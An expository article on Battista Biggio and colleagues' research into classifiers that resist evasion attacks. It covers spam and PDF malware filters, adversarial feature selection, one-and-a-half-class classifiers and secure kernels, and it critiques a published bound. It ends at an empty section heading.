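# Battista Biggio's work on classifiers that are harder to evade: feature selection, one-and-a-half-class classifiers and secure kernels

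## Evasion attacks and the first defences, 2004 to 2014

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that somebody is trying to fool. One of its oldest problems is spam. A spam filter learns from past emails which words tend to mark spam, and the spammer rewrites the message until it gets through. Researchers call this an evasion attack, because the attacker changes a malicious sample at test time so that the classifier labels it legitimate, without interfering with its training. Malware writers do the same with infected files.

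Battista Biggio received his doctorate in 2010 from the University of Cagliari, where he is now a full professor. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Corona and colleagues urged designers to simulate likely attacks before deployment and build in countermeasures, instead of waiting for new attacks to appear. Between 2015 and 2017, Biggio and his co-authors proposed several classifiers that are harder to evade. Fei Zhang and Patrick Chan, Paolo Russu, and Ambra Demontis led several of these projects, which drew on a decade of earlier attacks and defences.

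### How a filter scores an email

A text filter first turns each email into a feature vector x, a list of numbers. In the simplest case each number is 1 if the email contains a given word and 0 if it does not. A linear classifier then computes a score, the discriminant function:

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here d is the number of words on the list, w_j is the weight of word j, and b is a constant called the bias. The classifier labels an email malicious if its score is zero or above, and legitimate if it is below zero. Words typical of spam get positive weights and words typical of ordinary mail get negative ones. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* that the widely used filter SpamAssassin is linear. A spammer can lower an email's score under such a filter by misspelling a bad word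 ("cheap" becomes "che4p"), which turns a 1 into a 0, or by inserting good words, which turns 0s into 1s.

Training means choosing w and b. The support vector machine (SVM), which most of the Cagliari papers use, chooses them by minimizing

½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training sample and −1 for a legitimate one. The sum on the right is the hinge loss. A sample costs nothing if it lies on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size, and the cost grows in a straight line as the score slides the wrong way. The term on the left is the regularizer, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Small weights leave a wide margin between the boundary and the nearest training samples, which generally helps on new data. The constant C sets the exchange rate: a large C pushes the SVM to fit the training data closely, a small C favours small weights.

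A linear boundary is sometimes too crude. The SVM can bend it by comparing each new sample with the training samples:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Training sets the coefficients αᵢ, and the kernel k measures the similarity between two samples, x and xᵢ. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²), and the Laplacian kernel is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₁). Both equal 1 when the samples coincide and fall towards 0 as the samples move apart, and γ controls how fast they fall.

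The subscripts stand for norms, which measure the size of a vector. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For the vector (3, 0, −4), they are 7, 5 and 4. If each feature records whether a word appears in an email, the ℓ1 distance between two emails is the number of words that appear in only one of them.

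The norm represents how hard a change is for the attacker. An ℓ1 norm favours sparse attacks, which change a few features, possibly by a lot, while an ℓ2 norm favours dense attacks, which change many features slightly. Demontis and colleagues explain that a dense attack on a photograph looks like a faint blur, and a sparse attack looks like salt-and-pepper noise. Spammers fit the sparse case because they want to keep their messages readable.

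### The attacker's problem, in two forms

One way to pose the attacker's problem is to minimize the distance c(x′, x) between a malicious sample x and its altered version x′, subject to g(x′) < 0. For a linear classifier and ℓ2 distance, the solution lies just past the nearest point on the boundary, x − g(x)·w/‖w‖₂². *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2015, posted online in 2020) measures a classifier's security by its hardness of evasion, which is the average of this minimum distance over all malicious samples. For a spam filter, it is the average number of words a spammer must alter.

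In the other form, the attacker has a fixed budget and seeks the lowest score within it, minimizing g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max. This is also easy for a linear spam filter. The attack in Biggio, Fumera and Roli's *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014) goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest. It obfuscates positive-weight words that the email contains and inserts negative-weight words that it lacks, until the budget runs out. The Cagliari group prefers this form for testing because a spam email that only just crosses the boundary is caught as soon as the defender slightly tightens the threshold, and it may also be caught if the attacker was working from an imperfect copy of the filter.

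The quality of that copy depends on what the attacker knows. In a perfect-knowledge attack, she has the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. In a limited-knowledge attack, she knows the features and the kind of classifier, but must collect similar data, train a surrogate on it, attack the surrogate and hope that the attack also works on the target. Perfect knowledge is a pessimistic assumption, but it is the more useful test of a defence because a classifier that withstands it does not depend on secrecy.

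Researchers summarize such tests in a security evaluation curve, which plots the detection rate against the attacker's budget. At a budget of zero, the curve shows the classifier's ordinary performance. The more slowly it falls from there, the harder the classifier is to evade. Researchers measure every point on the curve at the same false positive rate, often 1%, which is the share of legitimate samples that the classifier labels malicious. Without this limit, a useless filter that blocked all mail would count as impossible to evade.

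Biggio and his co-authors showed with an example why the curve is useful. They trained eight linear spam filters, using an SVM and logistic regression (another linear method) with word lists of 1,000 to 20,000 words. They measured performance by the area under the detection curve at false positive rates up to 10%. The eight filters performed very similarly on untouched mail. Their results differed under attack, though every filter failed completely once the spammer could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words performed best however many words the spammer could change, but a designer could not have known to choose it from the results on untouched mail.

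Two data sets recur in this work. One is the TREC 2007 email corpus, a public benchmark with 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. The other is a collection of 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious PDF files. A PDF is a hierarchy of objects, each with a keyword for its type. The keyword /PageLayout, for instance, marks an object that describes how a page looks. Zhang and colleagues found 114 distinct keywords in the first 1,000 files and used the number of times each appeared in a file, capped at 100, as a feature.

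The PDF attacker has fewer options than the spammer. She can easily add objects, along with their keywords, by appending a new version to the file, but removing an embedded object is likely to corrupt the file. The experiments therefore allow keyword counts to increase but not decrease, which adds the constraint x′ ≥ x to both forms of the problem.

### Training against a worst case

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2017 history of the field, dates the field's beginning to 2004. In that year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Dalvi's group also proposed a defence that treated filtering as a game. They worked out the spammer's best response to a given filter, then adjusted the filter to account for it.

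Globerson and Roweis (2006) assumed a more damaging adversary, one that deletes from each training sample the features whose absence does the most harm to the classifier. Their classifier is trained to minimize its loss under these deletions. They showed how to train it by quadratic programming, a standard kind of optimization, and tested it on spam and handwritten digits.

A spammer wants an email to sell something as well as get past the filter, so changes that hurt the filter don't always help the attacker. A worst case of this sort assumes they do. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) instead gave each side its own objective and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

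The Cagliari group had two objections, which Russu (2017) sets out in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a doctoral thesis that Biggio co-supervised. The first is the amount of computation required. Game-theoretic methods repeatedly simulate attacks and readjust the classifier during training, and the worst-case methods also need more time and memory than the plain versions of the same algorithms. The second is that a unique equilibrium is guaranteed only if the attacker's objective is twice differentiable, and the ℓ1 distance is not differentiable at zero. The theory therefore does not cover sparse attacks, which are the kind spammers make.

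For practical purposes, I would give more weight to the burden, which affects every user of these methods, than to the kink, which matters for one family of guarantees.

 Globerson and Roweis's method, for one, handles sparse deletions directly.

### The rule of thumb of even weights

Globerson and Roweis begin their paper with a simpler idea that was already in circulation. A robust classifier should not put too much weight on any single feature, and a common way to prevent that is to use a regularizer that spreads the weight across features. They thought this approach was too generic, but others liked it because it left training almost as simple as before.

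A small example shows why even weights can make a filter harder to evade. A spam email contains three words, so x = (1, 1, 1), and the bias is b = −3. One filter has weights (4, 1, 1) and another has (2, 2, 2). Both give the email a score of 6 − 3 = +3 and catch it. If the spammer misspells the first word, the uneven filter's score drops to 2 − 3 = −1 and the email gets through. The even filter's score drops only to 4 − 3 = +1, and the spammer has to misspell a second word to bring it to −1. For this email, the hardness of evasion is 1 for the uneven filter and 2 for the even one.

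Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli developed the idea for spam filters, and their work supplied a measure called weight evenness. Sort the absolute weights from largest to smallest. For each k from 1 to d, let s_k be the share of the total weight that the k heaviest features hold. Then

E = 2/(d − 1) · [d − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)]

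For (4, 1, 1) the shares are 4/6, 5/6 and 1, which sum to 2.5, so E = 0.5. For (2, 2, 2) they are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which sum to 2, so E = 1. A classifier that puts all its weight on one feature scores 0. Demontis and colleagues later used a simpler version, ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞), which also gives 0.5 and 1 for the first two examples.

In *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010), Biggio, Fumera and Roli looked for more even weights by testing two standard ways of building classifier ensembles. Bagging trains each member on a random resample of the training data, and the random subspace method trains each member on a random subset of the features. The average of several linear classifiers is itself linear, and its weights may be more even because a member whose subset lacks a dominant word has to rely on words to which the others give little weight. According to Zhang and colleagues, the group's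 2009 work had introduced hardness of evasion to show that such averaging can make a filter harder to evade.

Weight evenness depends only on the weights, not on which words occur in spam, and Zhang and colleagues later found almost no correlation between it and hardness of evasion. Evening out the weights can also make a filter miss spam when nobody is attacking. For instance, an email that contains only the first word of the example scores +1 under the uneven filter and −1 under the even one. Demontis and colleagues call the early schemes heuristic, since nobody had yet worked out when evening out the weights helps.

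### The gradient attack of 2013

Spreading weight evenly across features makes linear classifiers harder to evade, and by 2013 some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers might not need this protection. Šrndić and Laskov had built a PDF malware detector using an SVM with the RBF kernel, and their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the kernel's transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli recall asking what would happen if an attack were designed specifically for a nonlinear classifier. The gradient of the classifier's score g, the vector of its slopes along each feature, gives the direction in which the score changes fastest.

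Šrndić and Laskov worked with the Cagliari group on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues. The attack tries to make a malicious sample look as harmless as possible to the classifier, within a fixed limit on how much the sample may change. It starts from the malicious sample, takes a small step against the gradient of the classifier's score, and projects the sample back into the permitted region if the step exceeds the limit. It repeats this until the improvement becomes negligible. Where features are whole numbers, as with keyword counts, it picks the permitted change that best matches the gradient.

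Biggio and his colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade a linear SVM almost every time, whatever the value of C. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually /Linearized, until that keyword's count reached the cap, and then moved to the next. The RBF SVM took more changes to evade, but the attack succeeded against it too. Limiting the attacker's knowledge protected the classifiers very little, since an attacker using a surrogate trained on just 100 samples succeeded nearly as often as one with perfect knowledge.

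Neural networks at first looked much more robust. The reason turned out to be that their score is almost flat far from the boundary, which left the attack without a slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a mimicry term to the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples, h sets how far each one's influence reaches, and λ sets how strongly the term pulls the attack towards them. With this term, the attack evaded many networks that had seemed safe. It also did better against the RBF SVM, but worse against the linear SVM, where the term only lengthened the attack's path.

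In an experiment with handwritten digits, the attack altered an image of a "3" to pass for a "7". With the mimicry term, the altered image came to look like a mixture of the two digits. Without it, the image barely resembled a "7", but the linear SVM still accepted it because the attack had made it unlike a "3".

Samples like this can end up far from all the training data, in regions where training does little to determine the sign of g. With an RBF kernel, all the kernel values shrink to zero far from every training sample, so g(x) approaches b. If b is negative, the classifier labels all of that empty space legitimate. An attacker with limited knowledge cannot fully rely on this, because her surrogate and the real classifier may disagree there, but an attacker with perfect knowledge can check how the real classifier labels those regions.

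Biggio and colleagues called such regions "blind spots" and proposed penalizing them so that the boundary encloses the legitimate data more tightly. An attacker would then have to imitate legitimate samples, which is harder to do with a file that must still contain a working exploit. They expected the tighter boundary to cause some more false positives. The group turned the idea into working designs from 2015.

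## Choosing features with the attacker in mind, 2015 to 2016

Designers of spam filters often shorten the list of words a filter uses before training it. This step, called feature selection, saves time and memory, and the filter may be just as accurate on ordinary mail. But by 2015 several research groups, including Biggio's, had found that a shorter list could make a filter easier to evade.

Suppose six words usually appear together in spam, and a filter gives each a weight of 1 and has a bias of −3. An email containing all six scores +3, and the spammer has to misspell four of them to bring the score below zero. Because the six words carry much the same information, the designer can drop three without losing accuracy. After retraining, the remaining three have a weight of 2 each. The email still scores +3, but the spammer now has to misspell only two words to evade the filter.

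Zhang, Chan and Daniel Yeung, of the South China University of Technology, collaborated with Biggio and Fabio Roli to design a method of feature selection that takes this work into account.

### Adding security to the objective

The method represents a choice of features by a vector θ with one entry per feature, 1 for a feature the classifier keeps and 0 for one it drops. For a given number of features m, it looks for the θ that maximizes

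G(θ) + λS(θ), subject to θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_d = m

G(θ) is the accuracy on unaltered data of a classifier trained on the chosen features. S(θ) is how hard that classifier is to evade, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to make evasion harder.

The authors call S a regularization term, a name that in an SVM normally refers to the penalty on the weights. Here the SVM keeps that penalty and trains as usual on the features it receives, while S affects only which features are chosen. Both terms move the solution away from the best fit to the training data and towards some other property.

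Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the method builds one up greedily. In its forward version, it repeats these steps:

1. Add each unused feature to the current subset in turn, and train a classifier on each of the resulting candidates.
2. Estimate G and S for each candidate by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation. Estimating S requires a simulated evasion attack.
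3. Divide λ by the largest S among the candidates.
4. Keep the feature that gives the highest total, and stop once the subset has m features.

The backward version starts with all the features and in each round drops the one whose removal gives the highest total. Apart from the S term, both versions are standard procedures.

Step 3 divides S because S is a distance, and its size can depend on how many features the subset has. After rescaling, the security term can never exceed λ. Suppose λ is 0.5, and one candidate has 97% accuracy and takes four changed words to evade, while another has 96% accuracy and takes five. Their totals are 0.97 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 1.37 and 0.96 + 0.5 × 5/5 = 1.46. This method therefore chooses the second candidate, which is harder to evade, although ordinary selection would choose the first for its accuracy.

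For a linear classifier and ℓ2 distance, the simulated attack has a closed-form solution that moves a sample x by g(x)/‖w‖₂, so S is the average distance of the malicious samples from the boundary. For other differentiable classifiers, the attack uses gradient descent. It steps down the slope of g while the sample is still classified as malicious and, once the sample has crossed the boundary, steps back towards the original to shorten the distance.

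On a curved boundary, this descent can stall where g is flat. The 2013 attack handled this problem with its mimicry term. Zhang and colleagues instead run the descent twice, from the malicious sample and from the nearest sample that the classifier labels legitimate, and keep the result closer to the original malicious sample. For words and keyword counts, the attack makes whole-number changes, much as the 2013 attack did.

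### The spam and PDF experiments

The spam experiment used a linear SVM and the TREC 2007 emails. The first 5,000 emails yielded more than 20,000 words, which the researchers cut to 500 to keep the computation manageable. They chose the 500 by information gain, a standard measure of how useful a word is for predicting an email's class. This measure doesn't take the attacker into account, and the new method could choose only among those 500 words.

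In each of five runs, the researchers drew 5,000 of the remaining emails, trained on half and tested on the other half. They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose 0.5, allowing at most a 1% loss in the detection of unaltered spam. They then compared their method with ordinary forward selection on lists of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words.

The two methods performed about equally well on unaltered spam. The new method always detected significantly more spam under attack, whether the attacker had perfect knowledge or worked from a surrogate trained on 500 emails. But a spammer who could change 20 words still evaded the filter almost every time, even with only a surrogate, if she knew which words were on the list.

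For PDF malware, the researchers used an RBF SVM, backward elimination and a λ of 0.9. They ran the experiment ten times, with 500 files for training and 500 for testing, and kept 23, 46, 68 or 91 of the 114 keywords. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file. The new method did better on average in most cases, but its results varied much more between runs than they had for spam. They suggest that the smaller training sets and the nonlinear boundary caused this variation.

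Few of the differences under perfect knowledge were statistically significant. Under limited knowledge, the advantage was significant for 23, 46 and 68 keywords, except when the attacker could add no more than about three. The evidence for the method is solid for spam. For PDF files, it is weakest in the more demanding test, where the attacker knows the classifier exactly.

### The search for a cheaper measure

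Simulating so many attacks is slow. To build lists of every length from 1 to 499 words out of 500, forward selection must score about 125,000 candidate subsets, each with several rounds of training and attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that designers usually select features offline, where time matters less. They still checked whether weight evenness, which requires no simulated attack, could replace S.

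They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and compared the two measures. They found almost no correlation, which surprised them because it contradicted earlier work on even weights, including Biggio's. Their explanation is that weight evenness doesn't depend on the data. It doesn't depend on the bias either. The even filter in the earlier example, with weights (2, 2, 2) and a bias of −3, took two misspellings to evade. With a bias of −5.5, its weights would be just as even, but the same email would score only +0.5 and one misspelling would be enough.

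The experiment rules out weight evenness as a substitute for S in this method, but it is weaker evidence against evening out weights in general. Classifiers trained the same way on small samples may not differ much in evenness, and a real relationship can be hard to detect over a narrow range.

The PDF experiment suggested another shortcut, in which a designer could favour keywords that are rare in legitimate files, without training or attacking any classifier. The method had mostly kept keywords that were more common in malware than in legitimate files. This makes sense when the attacker can add keywords but not remove them, since she cannot imitate a file that lacks a keyword her own file contains. Researchers call this kind of selection a filter method (unrelated to spam filters). A wrapper method instead retrains the classifier for each candidate subset of features.

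Wu and Li (2018), in *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, built a filter method by adding a term for robustness under attack to a popular algorithm that picks features closely related to the class but not to each other. They compared it with the 2016 wrapper and two ordinary methods on spam and PDF malware. Their method performed better under attack, took less time and had comparable accuracy, though they tested it only against attackers with perfect knowledge.

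Later work combines feature selection with randomness. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection*, Fuyong Zhang, Li and Ren (2024) add features one at a time, balancing accuracy and robustness, and train an SVM on every intermediate subset. They then use a random group of these SVMs for each prediction, so the attacker has no fixed classifier to target.

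Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, replace the simulated attack with a test that takes much less computation, in which they add random noise to each feature and measure how much the accuracy changes. Their ensemble cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 32%, compared with 51% without the feature selection. However, they used only 600 synthetic samples with ten features, and random noise is a much milder test than an attacker who looks for the worst change.

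### Do fewer features weaken security?

Other researchers disputed the idea that dropping features helps the attacker. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues used principal component analysis to replace the original features with a smaller set of weighted mixtures. Attackers who knew about the defence had to make changes up to five times as large, and accuracy on unaltered data usually fell by only 0.5 to 2%.

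This is weak evidence about feature selection, because a PCA mixture can draw on every original feature. Carlini and Wagner (2017) later found, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, that the PCA defence made a simple neural network more robust, but still less robust than an ordinary convolutional network (the standard type for images) with no defence.

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, objected that the 2016 paper compared classifiers by the total change an attacker must make. They argued that changing five words out of ten is a bigger distortion than changing five out of a thousand, and should be easier to detect. They proposed dividing the smallest successful change by f^(1/p), where f is the number of features and p identifies the norm. The divisor is therefore f for ℓ1 and 1 for ℓ∞.

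Bao and colleagues tested logistic regression on handwritten digits, ransomware and PDF malware, using an ℓ1 penalty that drops many features by setting their weights to zero. On the digits, evading the classifier with all 784 pixels took three times as much total ℓ1 change as evading the one with 10 pixels, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. After normalization, however, the 10-pixel classifier required more change than the 784-pixel one, seven times as much under ℓ2 and ten times as much under ℓ∞, though its accuracy was about 4.5% lower. They also found that the statistical difference between altered and genuine samples was larger when the classifier used fewer features.

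Much of the disagreement is thus about units, and the right unit depends on what takes the attacker effort. A spammer spends effort on each word she changes, however many words are on the filter's list, so the total is the sensible measure for her. In both papers, a shorter list can make evasion easier by that measure. The normalized distance is more relevant if the defender also runs an anomaly detector, or if the attacker can shift every feature slightly. In that last case, each feature the designer drops reduces the total change the attacker can make.

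Experiments by elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* fit this pattern. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect network intrusions against attacks that could change every feature by up to the same amount. Attacks generally succeeded less often against networks with 30 features than against those with the full 123. With only 12 features, some attacks became more successful again, perhaps because any change then affected a very important feature.

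*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), which selects features for their stability under adversarial changes, similarly shows the risk of removing too many features. With about 120 features, its test accuracy was 53%, against 72% for the ordinary version of the same network. With 256 features, it outperformed an ordinary version that used more features.

No single selection method seems to be always safe, either. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, tried four ordinary methods with five classifiers on malware data. Some of their attacks corrupted the training data, and others added one carefully chosen number to every feature of every test sample. All four methods reduced the SVM's loss of accuracy, but none helped every classifier against every attack, and PCA often made the attacks on test samples more damaging.

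### Features the attacker cannot change

Adding the same number to every feature of a malware file may be impossible in practice. Zhang and colleagues recognized a similar problem in their own method, where the smallest change in feature space may not correspond to any real file. They suggested listing the manipulations that existing tools can perform on real samples and limiting the simulated attacker to those. The attacks might then be weaker, but each would produce a real file.

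Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much this matters in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They used EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files, then runs the modified files in an isolated environment to check that they still do harm. One target was a version of Šrndić and Laskov's RBF SVM with 6,087 features that record where objects sit in a file's structure. EvadeML failed on 16% of the test files. After the team retrained the SVM on simulated attacks that could change any feature, EvadeML failed on 62%.

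The team then looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change without breaking the malware. They found eight, typically linked to the parts of the file that launch the malicious code. When they barred the simulated attacks from changing these eight features and retrained the SVM again, EvadeML failed on 87% of the files.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to find such features, because legitimate files may have them too. When Tong and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty to cut the list to eight features, only three were conserved, and the classifier was easy to evade. A classifier that used only the eight conserved features withstood EvadeML completely, but it performed poorly at low false positive rates and some other attacks evaded it. Conserved features therefore seem more useful as limits on the simulated attack than as a complete feature list. In the 2016 method, a designer could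 apply the same limits when computing S.

Other researchers do select features by how easily an attacker can alter them. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (2024), elShehaby and Matrawy rated network traffic features this way and discarded the easiest to alter, which made evasion much harder while detection remained solid. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) reports a larger effect for a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a file according to the most similar training files. Every malware sample in the test evaded the classifier when it used a standard feature set called EMBER, but its robustness was 93.5% when it used features the researchers had selected by hand.

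## Drawing the boundary around legitimate data, from 2015

The 2013 attack had exposed blind spots, regions far from all training data that a classifier happens to label legitimate. Choosing features carefully does not address them. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, proposed a system that labels most of this space malicious.

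Blind spots arise because training counts errors only on the training samples, so the label of a region without samples depends on how the boundary happens to extend into it. Suppose a spammer pads a message with two hundred words from ordinary mail, about cricket, invoices and school runs. No legitimate email looks like that, but a linear filter adds up the words' negative weights and gives the message a very low spam score. Labelling such regions malicious should cause few false positives, since legitimate mail rarely falls there, and it leaves the attacker much less room to evade the filter.

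A one-class SVM learns from legitimate samples alone, draws a closed boundary around most of them and labels everything outside malicious. But it doesn't use what the designer knows about spam, so a spam email that shares most of its words with ordinary mail ends up inside the boundary. Shrinking the boundary to exclude that email would block legitimate mail too.

### One and a half classes

The 2015 system combines both kinds of training, hence its name, the one-and-a-half-class (1.5C) classifier. It gives each sample three scores. The first, g₁, comes from an ordinary two-class SVM, g₂ from a one-class SVM trained on legitimate samples, and g₃ from a one-class SVM trained on malicious samples. A final one-class SVM, the combiner, takes the three scores z(x) = (g₁(x), g₂(x), g₃(x)) as its features and learns from legitimate samples only. With an RBF kernel, and with the sign set so that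 high scores mean malicious, its score is

g(x) = b − Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖₂²)

where the xᵢ are legitimate training samples and no αᵢ is negative. The score is low only when a sample's three scores resemble those of legitimate samples. The padded email fails this test. Its two-class score is far lower than that of any real email, so the combiner labels it malicious for looking too legitimate.

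Biggio and colleagues tested the system on spam and PDF malware. For spam they used 5,000 TREC emails, with 500 words as features, and a linear two-class SVM. For PDFs they used 2,000 files, with the 114 keyword counts as features, and an RBF two-class SVM. They ran each experiment five times, training on half the data and testing on the other half. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, up to 1% false positives. An attacker with limited knowledge had a surrogate training set one-fifth the size of the real one and labelled it by querying the target.

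On untouched spam, the 1.5C system and the two-class SVM both performed very well, while the one-class SVMs detected very little. Under attack, the two-class SVM's performance dropped sharply whether or not the attacker knew the trained classifier, while the 1.5C system's performance fell more gradually. The one-class SVMs did somewhat better on PDFs, where they detected more malware than the two-class SVM once the attacker could add enough keywords. The 1.5C system clearly outperformed both kinds of SVM under attack, but its performance on untouched files was slightly lower.

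These results are encouraging partly because the researchers tuned every SVM for ordinary accuracy, not for resistance to the attack. They also aimed the attack at the whole system, following the gradient from the combiner back through the three scores. But when a sample's scores are far from those of all legitimate samples, every exponential in the formula is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes. An attack that follows the gradient may then stall even if a small change would succeed. Biggio and colleagues ran the attack from several starting points and kept the best result, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

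In his thesis, Russu adapted the idea to random forests, which classify a sample by the votes of many decision trees. A forest's score changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. His version combines a forest with a one-class SVM trained on benign files, and trains a second one-class SVM on their two outputs. He tested it on PDFs containing JavaScript and on Flash files. The features were the 100 most informative calls to built-in functions.

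The simulated attacker added the calls found in benign files to each malicious one. The forests proved very vulnerable to this, especially on Flash files, while the combined system kept most of its detection rate. On untouched files, the combined system did about as well as the best forest. But Russu changed only the feature values and built no working malware, and the attack was fixed and did not account for the combined system. A malicious file containing the calls of dozens of benign ones is unusual, so a one-class SVM ought to catch it. An attacker who knew about the second stage would add fewer calls and choose them more carefully.

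### Enclosing the data with a single kernel classifier

An SVM can also enclose the legitimate data without extra classifiers. In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (2016), Russu, Demontis and colleagues argued that choosing the right kernel and error costs can achieve this. Russu's thesis explains the reasoning.

With an RBF or Laplacian kernel, the classifier's score approaches the bias b far from all the data, so Russu concludes that the boundary encloses the legitimate class if b is zero or above. This holds for a positive b. If b is zero, the score can approach zero from below, so the distant region counts as legitimate. The designer also has to check b after setting the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, because moving the threshold amounts to changing b.

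The rest of the advice concerns the score drop Δg, the fall in score when the attacker changes x into x′. Write aᵢ for αᵢyᵢ, which is positive for malicious training samples and negative for legitimate ones. Then

Δg = Σᵢ aᵢ [k(x, xᵢ) − k(x′, xᵢ)]

Russu derives the following upper bound, with p = 1 for the Laplacian kernel and p = 2 for the RBF kernel:

Δg ≤ (1 − exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ)) Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

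He draws three recommendations from it. Designers should use a Laplacian kernel against sparse attacks and an RBF kernel against dense ones, so that the attacker's changes affect the exponent as little as possible. They should set different penalties C for errors on the two classes, since C caps the size of the coefficients. They should also lower γ, perhaps only for the malicious training samples.

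Giving each class its own γ makes the kernel asymmetric, and standard SVM training may then fail to converge. Russu works around this by using a sample's similarities to all the training samples as new features and training a linear SVM on them.

He tested the last two recommendations on PDFs containing JavaScript, using 5,000 files for training, 5,000 for testing and sparse attacks. Over five runs, Laplacian SVMs with unequal costs and those with unequal γ both detected more altered malware than the plain Laplacian SVM at 1% false positives, and unequal costs worked better. He chose the settings by simulating attacks on part of the training data. He admits this took a lot of computation, which is a drawback for a method meant to be no slower to train than an ordinary SVM.

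### What is wrong with the bound

The bound cannot be right as it stands. The sum on its right-hand side equals g(x) − b, so it can be rearranged to

g(x′) ≥ b + exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ)(g(x) − b)

If b were zero or above and a malicious sample started with a score above b, g(x′) could never fall below zero. Even if the attacker turned her file into an exact copy of a legitimate one, the classifier would still have to classify it as malicious.

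The derivation contains two errors. It starts from the claim that k(x′, xᵢ) is at least exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ) times k(x, xᵢ), based on the triangle inequality, which holds for distances but not for squared distances. If x′, x and xᵢ lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from x′ to xᵢ is 4, but the squared distances from x′ to x and from x to xᵢ add up to only 2. The claim therefore holds for the Laplacian kernel but not for the RBF kernel, which uses squared distances.

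The second error affects both kernels. Russu puts this lower limit on k(x′, xᵢ) into every term of the sum. This is valid only for malicious training samples, because legitimate ones have negative coefficients, which reverse the inequality. The bound therefore leaves out the attacker's gain from moving closer to legitimate data.

For the Laplacian kernel a correct version is easy to obtain. No single kernel value can change by more than 1 − exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖₁), so

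Δg ≤ (1 − exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖₁)) Σᵢ αᵢ

Smaller coefficients and a smaller γ lower this limit, but that alone does not make evasion harder. If the designer halves every coefficient and the bias, a given change lowers the score by half as much, but the score the attacker has to overcome is also halved, so she needs the same change as before.

The case for the Laplacian kernel over the RBF kernel rests on a sound intuition. Suppose one attacker raises a single keyword count by 10 and another raises ten counts by 1 each. The ℓ1 distance, which the Laplacian kernel uses, is 10 in both cases, while the squared ℓ2 distance, which the RBF kernel uses, is 100 for the first attacker and 10 for the second. The RBF kernel therefore reacts much more strongly to the concentrated change, which helps an attacker who wants to alter few features. This is a reason to try the Laplacian kernel, but it may not do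 better, since designers tune γ separately for each kernel. Russu's PDF test compared Laplacian classifiers only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they do better than RBF classifiers. The choice makes no difference for a spam filter that records only whether each word appears, because the two distances are equal when every feature is zero or one.

Using unequal costs is a heuristic supported by an experiment. SVM training requires the positive and negative coefficients to sum to zero, so a lower cap on the malicious coefficients also limits the total of the legitimate ones. Russu acknowledges that the best imbalance depends on the data and may be quite different from the one implied by the bound.

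A better reason than the bound for giving malicious samples a lower γ is that their influence then fades more slowly with distance. Far from the data, it outweighs the influence of legitimate samples, and the score approaches b from above. This closes the gap at b = 0 as long as malicious samples keep positive coefficients, which Russu's workaround does not ensure.

### The dispute over smoothness

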